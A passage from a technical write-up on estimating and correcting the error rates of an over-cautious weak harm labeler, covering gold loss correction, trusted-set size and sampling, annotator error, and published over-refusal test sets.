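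Correcting with the overall rates made one result worse. Deeper replies say "you" more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed a fall of 0.12 points. The standard correction divides the trend by the slope, 1 − ρ_s − ρ_u, which was about 0.46 for Haiku, so it raised the false trend to 2.02 points. Yue corrected a statistic rather than a training loss, but training a student with a single noise matrix also assumes that error rates are the same at every reply depth.

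### Tests on film reviews

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GLC on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, both labeled positive or negative. They corrupted the labels with two kinds of noise at eleven strengths from 0 to 1. Uniform noise replaces a share of the labels with random ones, and flip noise reverses each label with a probability equal to the strength. Their score, the area under the error curve, is roughly the average test error across all eleven strengths.

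The table shows the results with 5% trusted data, about 390 reviews for SST and 1,250 for IMDB. "Forward" uses the anchor method's matrix, and "forward gold" also trains on the trusted examples without correction. Distillation trains a network on the trusted examples alone, then blends its predictions with the weak labels.

| Area under the error curve (%) | No correction | Forward | Forward gold | Distillation | GLC |
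|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, uniform | 27.5 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 43.4 | 24.2 |
| SST, flip | 50.2 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 48.8 | 24.9 |
| IMDB, uniform | 26.7 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 35.5 | 25.0 |
| IMDB, flip | 49.2 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 25.2 |

GLC roughly halves the average error under flip noise, but this average overstates its benefit. At strengths above one half, most labels are reversed, so an uncorrected network learns to label good reviews as bad. If its error is 20% at strength 0.2, it should be about 80% at strength 0.8. Its average error is therefore near 50%, however well it handles moderate noise. GLC can use the trusted set to detect the reversal and undo it. Conservatively biased labels don't need this, because they are still "unsafe" more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

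Under uniform noise, which never reverses the labels, GLC beats no correction by 3.3 points on SST and 1.7 on IMDB. Even these gains provide little evidence about over-caution, because none of these text tests has labels that lean toward one class. With two classes, both kinds of noise give the classes equal error rates, so the corrected threshold stays at 0.5. An ideal uncorrected student would already make the right decisions as long as the slope was positive. GLC's gains must therefore come from how real networks train, perhaps because the matrix makes the weak and trusted labels agree better.

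### Labels from a weak classifier

In another test, closer to weak supervision, Hendrycks and colleagues trained image classifiers on correct labels for only ten epochs, then used them to label the training images for a stronger network. They flattened each classifier's predicted probabilities to add more errors, then drew the labels at random from them. Only 40% of the resulting labels were correct on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100. The weak classifier did not use an image's true label when labeling it, so the assumption behind GLC's estimate holds exactly.

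| Test error on CIFAR-10 (%) | 1% trusted | 5% trusted | 10% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.3 | 27.1 | 25.9 |
| Forward gold | 30.9 | 25.5 | 22.9 |
| Confusion matrix | 31.9 | 27.0 | 24.2 |
| Distillation | 60.4 | 28.1 | 17.8 |
| GLC | 26.9 | 21.9 | 19.2 |

With 500 trusted images (1%), GLC lowered the error by only 1.4 points. With 5,000, it lowered the error by 6.7 points, though distillation did slightly better. Distillation depends on a network trained only on the trusted images, and that network had a 63% error with 500 images and a 31% error with 5,000. GLC uses the trusted set mainly to fill in a table, which takes far fewer examples. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. With 5% trusted data, the error was 68.7% for GLC and 88.3% for distillation. With 25%, it was 40.8% for GLC and 39.7% for distillation.

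The uncorrected network did surprisingly well given that 60% of its training labels were wrong. The errors were spread over nine other classes, so the right class was usually still the most common label for a given kind of image. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the weak labels probably had low bias. In contrast, an over-cautious harm labeler can mislabel a safe request only as unsafe, and it repeats this error on similar requests. That leaves more bias to correct, but the bias is also harder to describe with a single matrix.

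### Why a confusion matrix does worse

The confusion-matrix method in the table also uses the first network and the trusted set, but it counts the network's top predictions instead of averaging its probabilities. This loses information needed to estimate the false-alarm rate correctly. If the labeler flags 30% of safe requests overall, the estimate depends on how those false alarms are distributed. When every kind of safe request is flagged equally often, the network's top prediction for each one is "safe", and the estimated rate is zero. When the false alarms fall mostly on borderline requests, the top prediction is "unsafe" for three of the eight trusted requests above, and the estimate is 0.375.

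The weak-classifier test shows the same bias. A network trained on the labels was right on roughly 72% of images, while the labels were right on only 40%, so a matrix of its top predictions makes the labels look much more accurate than they are. With 1% trusted data, correcting with this matrix gave worse results than leaving the labels uncorrected. The method did better on the film reviews, averaging 24.4 on SST and 22.5 on IMDB across all settings, compared with 23.3 and 22.0 for GLC.

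In one test, on CIFAR-100 with flip noise and 5% trusted data, giving GLC the true matrix instead of its averaged estimate improved its score by only 0.96 points. Flip noise sends each class to one other class, so 25 trusted images per class are enough to find the few large entries. Most of the remaining errors came from the network itself, and a better matrix can't fix those. In Patrini and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the anchor estimate lowered accuracy on the same images by more than 50 points.

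Hendrycks and colleagues also tried correcting the first network's overconfidence and adjusting the matrix to match the overall share of each label, but neither helped. Overconfidence could matter more for a two-class harm labeler. It could lower the predicted chance of a false alarm for every trusted safe request, and averaging over those requests wouldn't remove the error because they would all share it.

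### Rule-made labels on text

*WALNUT* (Zheng, Shu and colleagues, 2021) tested GLC on text with weak labels from real hand-written rules, such as keyword lists, and about 20 verified examples per class in most tasks. Four tasks classify whole documents by topic, sentiment or whether a news story is fake. The other four classify single words, for example to find names of people or diseases. The scores below are averages over six language models. "Learned weights" uses the trusted examples to decide how much each weak label counts.

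| Average F1 (%) | Document tasks | Word tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Verified examples only | 68.7 | 60.3 |
| Weak labels only | 71.9 | 55.9 |
| Both, without correction | 73.6 | 58.0 |
| Learned weights | 69.2 | 56.4 |
| GLC | 68.6 | 65.3 |

A harm label describes a whole request, so the document tasks are the closer match, and on those GLC trailed simple mixing by 5 points. This may be because 20 examples give only a rough estimate of each row, or because keyword rules make errors that depend on the words in the text, which breaks the constant-rate assumption as alarming wording does.

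GLC's lead of more than 7 points on the word tasks is more encouraging. The rules for these tasks tend to be precise but cover few cases, so they probably miss many names and rarely mark other words as names. If so, the errors are heavily one-sided, like an over-cautious labeler's, but in the opposite direction. Zheng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Other uses of a trusted set

A developer can also skip training a second network and apply the matrix from the second step at prediction time, as Zhang, Lee and Agarwal do. Hou, Qin and colleagues prove in *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* (2020) that this recovers every true label if the data are unlimited and each input clearly belongs to one class.

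Learning a weight for each example avoids the constant-rate assumption. A weakly labeled example gets more weight if training on it lowers the loss on the trusted set, and less if training on it raises that loss. If the trusted set contains a harmless question about ending a computer process, training on a similar question mislabeled "unsafe" would raise the loss, so that example would get less weight. Hendrycks and colleagues compared GLC with an early version of this method by Ren and colleagues, and GLC did much better. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and 5% trusted data, GLC scored 9.0, the early version 30.5, and no correction 31.9 (lower is better).

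In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) weight a language model's training examples so that the trained model does as well as possible on a trusted set. They prove that the best weights go only to "useful" examples, which a model can fit perfectly while still being optimal on the trusted set. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to fit all the training data. But such a model could also memorize a false alarm on a request unlike anything in the trusted set, and that false alarm would then count as useful.

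Lowering an example's weight removes the request along with the bad response. This is a problem for over-refusal, because a model that never sees borderline requests doesn't learn to answer them. Xiao and colleagues instead keep the request, have the current model write new responses to it, and weight those. They report improved results in tests that include safety fine-tuning.

Developers can also use a trusted set to find suspicious labels for people to check. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss on a trusted set would change if a training example were given slightly more weight. They applied this to the helpful portion of Anthropic's preference data, and human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. That rate is good for choosing labels to review but too low for correcting them automatically.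 The trusted set determines which errors the method finds. Min and colleagues used a set of short, helpful answers to find labels that favored length, and a set of only 171 examples free of flattery to look for labels that rewarded flattery. Borderline requests with good answers would be the natural trusted set for finding false alarms, though the study did not test harm labels.

Label-cleaning networks learn to predict the correct label from the example and its weak label. Zheng and colleagues tested one such method, MLC. With BERT, it averaged about 72% on the document tasks, compared with 70% for GLC and 75% for simple mixing.

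CANOLA, the relabeling system from Nguyen and colleagues, tries to build a clean set without verified labels. It first accepts examples whose label matches a network's prediction, and later requires two networks to agree with the label. When a language model supplied the labels, CANOLA reduced the error rate from 19.0% to 16.3% on news topics and from 40.0% to 35.9% on Yahoo questions. But over-cautious labels could easily make the selection step fail. In the running example, both networks would learn to call borderline requests unsafe, so the 2,300 false alarms would enter the clean set and the 700 correctly labeled borderline requests would stay out.

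### Toxicity and harm labels

There seems to be no published test of GLC on over-cautious harm labels. The closest experiment is in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), where Nanda, Gowal and Uesato used Civil Comments. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments, 5% of their training data, and replaced the rest with predictions from partly trained BERT models. Like GLC, their loss correction estimated the matrix from trusted comments and applied it only to the weak labels. But they estimated it only from clear cases, such as comments that every annotator had called non-toxic.

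The estimated false-alarm rate was 5% and the miss rate 40%, so these labels leaned toward "safe". Nanda and colleagues also compared simple mixing and a network with separate outputs for weak and human labels. After further training on the human labels alone, all the methods had an AUC between 94.86% and 94.94%. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In theory, a class-conditional correction doesn't change that order, so AUC is a poor measure of whether the correction works. Nanda and colleagues report that the methods also ranked the same way on accuracy, which is better evidence that the correction added little once the model had trained on so many human labels.

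The correction didn't remove errors tied to particular words either. For every method, a non-toxic comment that mentioned an identity group, such as a religion, scored higher than another non-toxic comment about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. A single false-alarm rate can't represent this difference. Training only on the human labels helped very little, which suggests that much of the bias was in those labels or in BERT.

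Recent safety projects mostly correct the labels rather than the loss. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used three language models to relabel examples from nine datasets. The models agreed on 20,133 examples, and human experts decided the labels for the other 12,327. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a similar process of voting and expert checks, but keeps "borderline" as a separate label. Relabeling can fix individual errors without assuming a constant error rate, but it takes far more human work than estimating two error rates. Voting also misses false alarms that all the models share, because nobody reviews unanimous labels.

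Corrections go mostly toward "safe" in some datasets and toward "unsafe" in others. According to *Protect* (2025), a stronger "teacher" model changed about 21% of the labels in a safety classifier's training data, and most of the changes removed false alarms. If the teacher was right, the original labels leaned clearly toward "unsafe". *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found the opposite in a language model's labels for programmers' conversations. A small classifier trained on human-labeled data selected 1,874 of these labels for review, and the reviewers changed 155 from non-toxic to toxic and only 14 the other way. But they saw only about 1.5% of the conversations, and a classifier that is better at spotting missed toxicity than false alarms would produce the same imbalance.

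## How many trusted examples are needed, and which ones

The trusted set that illustrated gold loss correction had eight verified-safe requests. Three of them were borderline, the same proportion as in the full dataset, so the estimated false-alarm rate was exactly right. With one borderline request the estimate would have been 0.11, and with five it would have been 0.49. A few hundred verified requests are usually enough to estimate the rates, but the mix of borderline and clear-cut requests and the accuracy of the people who check them matter as much as the number.

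The sample-size calculations below apply to any two-class labels. The evidence on human checkers and borderline test sets comes mostly from harm labels, while the tests of the statistical formulas come from other fields, including medicine.

### Precision and sample size

Suppose a developer runs the weak labeler on n verified-safe requests and counts the false alarms. Hedderich and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is right on average, and that its variance is

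**variance = M(1 − M) / n**

where M is the true rate. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of this variance, so halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The table shows how many verified-safe requests a developer needs for a given margin.

| True false-alarm rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35 | 139 | 865 |
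| 0.30 (running example, overall) | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 0.77 (running example, borderline) | 69 | 273 | 1,701 |

The formula works badly when the miss rate is near zero, because a sample may contain no misses, which makes the estimated margin zero too. If n verified-unsafe requests contain no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so zero misses in 300 puts the rate below about 1%. The labeler in the running example has a 2% miss rate, so it would miss about six in 300.

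Nobody knows a request's true class before checking it, so finding 300 unsafe requests can take many checks. In the running example, where 20% of requests are unsafe, it takes about 1,500. If 2% were unsafe, it would take about 15,000.

Hedderich and colleagues tested their formula by drawing 500 trusted sets for each condition. The formula closely matched the measured errors on handwritten digits with artificial noise, and on clothing photos and Estonian names with real labeling errors, except when the samples were very small. Trusted sets with a fixed number of examples from each class usually gave better estimates than random samples. The difference was largest for the Estonian text, where about nine in ten words are not names. There, random sampling roughly tripled the squared error.

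Equal numbers aren't always best, though. In the running example, a random sample of 375 requests contains about 300 safe and 75 unsafe ones. The variances of the two estimated rates then sum to 0.00096, compared with 0.00123 for an equal split. It makes sense to check more safe requests because this labeler is more erratic on them. The best ratio is about 3.3 safe requests for each unsafe one.

Developers can also get a more precise false-alarm rate without any extra checking. The counting method ignores something they already know, which is the share of the whole pool that the labeler flagged (43.6% in the running example). Suppose they check 600 random requests and find that 55% of the flagged ones and 99.3% of the others are safe. The false-alarm rate is then

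ρ_s = (0.436 × 0.55) / (0.436 × 0.55 + 0.564 × 0.993) = 0.30

This estimate has a margin of error of 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 points from counting false alarms among the same 600 requests. The method doesn't improve the estimate of the miss rate, which still depends on only a few misses.

### How accurate the rates need to be

Better estimates of the noise matrix lead to better classifiers. In Hedderich and colleagues' experiments on clothing photos and Estonian names, the correlation between the expected error of the matrix and the classifier's average performance was −0.96 or stronger. The correlation was just as strong when they kept the number of clean training examples fixed, so the extra training data in larger trusted sets doesn't fully explain it. In a few cases with very small trusted sets, correction did worse than no correction.

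Those tasks have more than two classes, so their matrices have more entries that can be wrong. With two classes, a 5-point error in ρ_s moves the corrected threshold by 0.025. Even 81 verified-safe requests, with their 10-point margin of error, would usually put the threshold within 0.05 of the right value. The error in the corresponding cutoff on the clean probability is half the error in ρ_s divided by the slope, so it is larger when the slope is small. With a slope of 0.1, a 5-point error in ρ_s would move the clean cutoff by 0.25.

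Other uses of the rates need more precision. One is estimating how many requests are truly unsafe, which follows from averaging the identity behind the corrections over all requests:

share unsafe = (share flagged − ρ_s) / (1 − ρ_s − ρ_u)

Medical statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen formula, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to correct the scores that language models give when they grade other models' answers. In the running example, the formula gives a harmful share of 20% with the right rates, but 14% if the developer believes ρ_s is 0.35 and 25% if they believe it is 0.25. A trusted set large enough to set a threshold may therefore be too small to report how much traffic is harmful.

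### The wrong mix of requests

A random sample of 300 verified-safe requests from the running example contains about 112 borderline ones, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate on borderline requests to within 8 percentage points. The other 188 are enough to estimate the rate on non-borderline requests to within 2 points.

If a developer verifies only borderline requests because most of the false alarms fall there, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 0.77. Applying that rate to the whole dataset would raise the threshold to (1 + 0.77 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.875. The student would then stop refusing borderline requests, which the labeler flags 77% of the time, but it would also comply with any kind of harmful request that the labeler flags less than 87.5% of the time.

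For example, suppose 200 of the 2,000 harmful requests are mildly worded and the labeler flags 85% of them. It misses the other 30, which are most of its 40 misses. An ideal student catches all 200 with a threshold of 0.64 but answers all 200 with a threshold of 0.875. At the higher threshold, the student's miss rate is 10%, five times the labeler's.

The opposite mistake is to verify only easy requests, such as those on which checkers agreed immediately. The estimate would then be close to 0.02, and the threshold would stay at 0.50, as it did with the anchor method.

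The balance between safe and unsafe requests in the trusted set matters much less. Each error rate describes one true class, so a trusted set that is half unsafe can still give the right rates for a pool that is 20% unsafe. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this on a language model's judgments by varying the share of positive cases in the verified set from 30% to 70%, while the test data stayed at about 51%. The bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed below 0.007, while the paper's own method, which converts a judge's scores into expected true labels, was off by 0.14 at both extremes.

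This robustness depends on the labeler treating each class the same way in both datasets. Lee and colleagues state this assumption. A trusted set of borderline requests violates it because its safe requests are harder than those in the pool.

Error rates borrowed from another source can violate it too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models judged answers to exam questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a slope of 0.38 on a Qwen model's biology answers, but only 0.09 on a Gemma model's answers to the same questions. Applying the rates measured on one model's answers to the other's would have caused a large error, which dividing by the slope would then amplify. In one comparison, sharing the rates between two models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In a simulation with slopes of 0.3 and 0.6, the shared correction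 did worse than no correction.

Harm labels may be less extreme, but a developer who moves to a new pool of requests should still do at least a small new check.

### Sampling by kind of request and weighting back

A developer can check extra borderline requests without distorting the overall rate by dividing the pool into kinds of request, called strata, sampling each separately, and weighting each stratum's result by its share of the pool. The developer must sort the requests by something known for all of them, such as their wording, because the true labels are still unknown.

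In the running example, suppose a keyword list or a language model sorts the pool into 5,000 requests with alarming wording and 5,000 ordinary ones. The alarming group contains the 3,000 borderline safe requests and the 2,000 harmful ones. The developer can check 500 requests and chooses 400 of them from the alarming group.

| Group | In the pool | Checked | Found safe | Safe but flagged | Each check stands for |
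|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 5,000 | 400 | 240 | 184 | 12.5 requests |
| Ordinary | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 50 requests |

Without weights, the false-alarm rate would appear to be 186 out of 340, or 55%. With weights it is

ρ_s = (184 × 12.5 + 2 × 50) / (240 × 12.5 + 100 × 50) = 2,400 / 8,000 = 0.30

The same weights also work for the averages that gold loss correction takes over the trusted set. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the rest of the data, and weighting corrects for the difference when the sample was deliberately drawn from a different one.

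With 500 random checks, the developer would have found about 150 borderline safe requests and 100 harmful ones. The stratified sample contains 240 and 160. Its margin of error on the borderline rate is 5.3 points instead of 6.8. Its margin on the overall rate is about 3 points, compared with 4.5 for a simple count in the random sample. A developer also needs the separate rates to give each kind of request its own noise matrix.

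The sorting doesn't have to be accurate. If some borderline requests end up in the ordinary group, the weighted estimate is still right on average, as long as the developer samples at random within each group. But it is less precise, because each flagged request found in the ordinary group adds 0.6 points to the estimate, so checking only 20 or 30 ordinary requests would be unwise.

A small pilot can show how to divide the checks among groups. To divide theirs between two classes, Lee and colleagues first verify about 10 examples of each, then put more of the remaining checks into the class where the judge makes more errors. The same idea works for strata, although 10 examples are too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 10% one.

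### When the checkers make mistakes

The calculations so far treat the verified labels as correct, but human checkers disagree about harm quite often, particularly on hard cases. For the test set in *WildGuard* (2024), three annotators labeled each of 1,725 pairs of prompts and responses. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the response was. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) also reports a kappa of 0.55, for 225 prompts sampled from those that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. In most of those disagreements, the ratings were only one step apart on a four-point scale.

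Agreement can be much higher. In *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests the safety of Arabic language models, two annotators agreed on 91% to 94% of their decisions, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.89. They settled the remaining 45 disagreements with an adviser.

If half of the requests are unsafe, a kappa of 0.55 means two checkers agree 77.5% of the time. If every request has one correct label and the checkers' errors are independent, each checker is wrong about 13% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong about 5% of the time.

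The next table shows how such errors affect the estimates in the running example, assuming the checkers make mistakes equally often on safe and unsafe requests and their mistakes are independent of the weak labeler's.

| Checkers' error rate | Estimated ρ_s | Estimated ρ_u | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 13% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

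Errors in the trusted labels barely change the estimated false-alarm rate, but they make the estimated miss rate far too high. Safe requests are four times as common as unsafe ones, so a 5% error rate puts 400 safe requests among the "verified unsafe", alongside 1,900 that really are unsafe. The weak labeler correctly marks 280 of those 400 as safe, and each of these counts as a miss. With a single checker who is wrong 13% of the time, the two estimated rates are nearly equal, and most of the correction disappears. Checking more requests won't fix this, because the bias is the same at any sample size.

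Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that if both results depend on experts' unreliable readings, the new test looks less accurate than it is. It recommends having several experts interpret the same cases to measure and correct for their unreliability.

One such correction applies the Rogan–Gladen idea to the checkers. If e is the rate at which they call safe requests unsafe, the share of harmful requests that the weak labeler catches is

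1 − ρ_u = [(1 − e) × flagged − flagged but called safe] / [called unsafe − e × checked]

In a sample of 1,000 requests from the running example, with e = 0.05, the labeler flags 436. The checkers call 238 of those safe, and they call 230 of all 1,000 unsafe. The formula gives (0.95 × 436 − 238) / (230 − 50) = 0.98, so the miss rate is again 2%. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives similar formulas for both rates and for the true number of cases in each class.

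*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested this correction in simulations. It worked well when the two tests made independent errors but failed when they tended to make the same mistakes. It also sometimes gave impossible rates, above one or below zero, when fewer than 10% of cases were positive. This could easily happen with harm labels, since unsafe requests may be only a few percent of ordinary traffic.

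Shared mistakes are likely when alarming wording misleads both the weak labeler and the checkers. They also reverse the direction of the bias, making the labeler look better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96%, because it tends to find the same cases as the reference test. In the running example, suppose the checkers wrongly call 300 of the 2,300 flagged borderline requests unsafe and make no other errors. The estimated false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 27%, and the miss rate from 2% to 1.7%. A stricter policy that counted those 300 requests as unsafe would produce the same figures, so the mistake can't be detected from the figures alone.

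It should help if the checkers can't see the weak label or any explanation written by a language model. A developer can also test how much the conclusion depends on the checkers' accuracy. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans, recalculates its results for nine combinations of assumed error rates in the radiologists' diagnoses. Doing the same for harm labels takes a few minutes and would show whether the corrected threshold is stable or depends on optimistic assumptions about the checkers.

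### Several checkers or more requests

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, when comparing models under particular assumptions and with a large enough budget, labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones. For estimating a low miss rate, relabeling is more useful, as the last table shows.

Most of the damage comes from safe requests that a checker wrongly calls unsafe, so a second checker could review only the requests that the first called unsafe. A request would then count as unsafe only if both checkers agree. If each checker is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, this gives a false-alarm rate of 0.32, a miss rate of 0.03 and a threshold of 0.64. It takes about 1,230 readings for 1,000 requests. Even with checkers who are wrong 13% of the time, the threshold would be 0.63.

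The second checker has to review all of these requests, whatever the weak label was. Reviewing only the cases where the first checker and the weak labeler disagree would take less work, but it could only remove disagreements, so the weak labeler would look more accurate than it is.

Individual checkers also have consistent habits. A strict checker may be strict on hundreds of requests, and a large sample won't average that out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits when calculating how many ratings a reliable comparison of models needs. On a toxicity dataset, this raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20. Building a trusted set is a different task, but it seems sensible to divide the checking among several people even if each request gets only one or two readings.

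Extra checkers help only with some kinds of disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes. Sometimes annotators misapply the instructions, for example by judging the prompt instead of the response. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, as with a response that declines to answer but explains how to search for it. And sometimes annotators have different values, for example about sexual content. A majority vote can fix the first, but the second needs a clearer policy, and the third needs a decision by whoever is responsible for the policy. Voting on the last two would hide the problem, and three different voters might well decide the other way.

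*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items they are likely to disagree on and fewer to clear ones. The paper finds that the text alone predicts disagreement moderately well. For a trusted set, this would mean having more annotators label requests with alarming wording. A developer may also want to estimate a separate error rate for these requests.

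### Ready-made sets of borderline requests

Published test sets of harmless requests that look harmful, such as those used to measure safety classifiers' false alarms, could also supply trusted examples. Their usefulness would depend mainly on how closely they resemble the borderline requests in the developer's own pool.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTest* (2023), the oldest of the three below, with 25 prompts for each of ten types. Some use a word with a harmless second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about video games, historical events or fictional characters. The team also made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. Every prompt is a single English sentence. The team aimed for safe prompts that were clearly safe, so that the labels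 would hold under most policies.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to produce 80,000 prompts. One model wrote toxic prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into five that should be safe. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. If they labeled a prompt toxic, another model answered it, and the prompt stayed in the set if the three models labeled the answer safe.

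On a sample with expert labels, the three voters passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe, while human experts passed 8%. Few of the rewritten prompts were toxic, so Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the accepted ones are. They also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and kept 600 toxic prompts for contrast. Selecting by refusal probably favors any toxic prompts the voters missed, so the hard prompts are worth rechecking before anyone uses them as gold data.

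*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough human checking. One model wrote prompts meant to be harmless but seem dangerous, a second judged whether they were harmless, and a prompt stayed only if at least one model in a pool refused it. For the test set of 1,100 prompts, three human annotators then answered four questions about each prompt, and the team kept only those whose answers met all its conditions. The training set of about 15,000 prompts with responses didn't go through this human check.

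The last column of the table shows how often eight chatbots refused the prompts, on average, in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

| Set | Safe prompts | Who checked them | Selected by refusal? | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | The researchers who wrote them | No | 12% |
| OR-Bench, full set | 80,000 | Three language models | No | 6% |
| FalseReject, test set | 1,100 | Three annotators per prompt | Yes, by at least one model | 41% |

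All three sets are supposed to contain acceptable requests that look harmful, yet the same chatbots refused prompts from one set nearly seven times as often as prompts from another. The way the prompts were selected probably explains much of this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of a random sample from the full OR-Bench in Zhang and colleagues' test, but 43.8% of the hard prompts in Cui and colleagues' test. The two teams judged refusals differently, but that is unlikely to account for a fivefold difference.

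A weak labeler's false-alarm rate would probably be too high if measured on FalseReject or the hard part of OR-Bench, because those prompts were chosen after models similar to the labeler had refused them. On XSTest, the rate would probably be too low for recent models, since the FalseReject and OR-Bench teams both consider it too easy.

Policies on what counts as unsafe also differ. The FalseReject annotators looked for prompts that seem sensitive but that a model can answer safely in an appropriate context. One of the examples used to guide generation is a question about which pressure points can instantly stop vital functions in the human body. A martial arts teacher could have a good reason to ask this, but many developers would consider the request unsafe, and a labeler that flags it would be correct under their policy.

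A trusted set also contains less information if its prompts are related. The margins in this section assume independent examples, but OR-Bench has up to five rewrites of the same toxic prompt, and a labeler that flags one may well flag the others. If labels within each group of five had a correlation of 0.5, 300 prompts would provide only about as much information as 100 independent ones. Taking one prompt from each group avoids this, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts, is large enough to allow it.

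For these reasons, the published sets are a poor source for the ρ_s of a particular pool. They are more useful for comparing labelers before choosing one, and for showing checkers what a borderline request looks like. If their examples go into the trusted set at all, the checkers should first relabel them under the developer's own policy. The examples should also form a separate stratum, weighted by how common such requests are in the pool, and that weight will often be close to zero.

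### Separate data for testing

The developer has to keep some verified requests out of the trusted set to test the finished student. Gold loss correction trains on the trusted examples directly, and a large network may memorize them, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new requests. Tuning a threshold on the same examples used for testing causes a milder version of this problem. The statistical formulas also require the separation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the large-sample behavior of the Rogan–Gladen estimate on the assumption that the examples used to measure the judge's error rates are independent of the test examples.

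Ideally, a test set would resemble the traffic the student will receive, with extra borderline requests and the same kind of weights as above. It also needs harmful requests, because a student that answers everything would get a perfect score on borderline requests alone.

A language model could label a much larger test set, and the developer could then correct for its errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula. But this often gives a less precise estimate than using all the human labels for the test itself. Lee and colleagues show that a model judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be right at least 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise, even in the best case, where half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but one of OpenAI's smaller models was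 accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

Over-refusal is easier to measure automatically than harm, because the judge only has to recognize a refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) had two language models judge the same responses. The judges' over-refusal rates for the tested models correlated at 0.99, but their rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.36. Röttger and colleagues found that people also agree on refusals, with kappas between 0.89 and 0.97. So once people have verified that a set of borderline requests is safe, a language model can count the refusals, and people can spend most of their remaining effort on responses that may be harmful.

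The test set may need to be larger than the trusted set, because improvements can be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-refusal from 20% to 15%, a developer would need about 900 borderline requests for each student if the two students were tested on different requests. If both were tested on the same requests, about 220 would be enough, assuming 6% of requests changed from refused to answered and 1% changed the other way.

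## When errors concentrate on borderline requests

A well-drawn trusted set gives the right average false-alarm rate, but the standard corrections apply that average to every safe request. Whether this helps depends on how the false alarms are distributed. In the running example, three different labelers could all have a false-alarm rate of 0.30 and a miss rate of 0.02, and so the same noise matrix. One raises false alarms at random among all safe requests. Another raises them at random, but mostly among borderline requests. A third follows a fixed rule, so it always gives the same request the same label.

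The table shows how an ideal student would perform with each labeler after the standard correction, which moves the threshold to 0.64. Every request here is clearly safe or clearly harmful. The student can tell ordinary, borderline and harmful requests apart, and it has learned the fixed rule where there is one.

| | Spread evenly | Random, mostly borderline | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an "unsafe" label, ordinary safe request | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 or 1 |
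| Chance of an "unsafe" label, borderline safe request | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0 or 1 |
| Chance of an "unsafe" label, harmful request | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 or 1 |
| Safe requests refused | 0 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Harmful requests answered | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Highest possible agreement with new weak labels | 76% | 92% | 100% |

### Random false alarms

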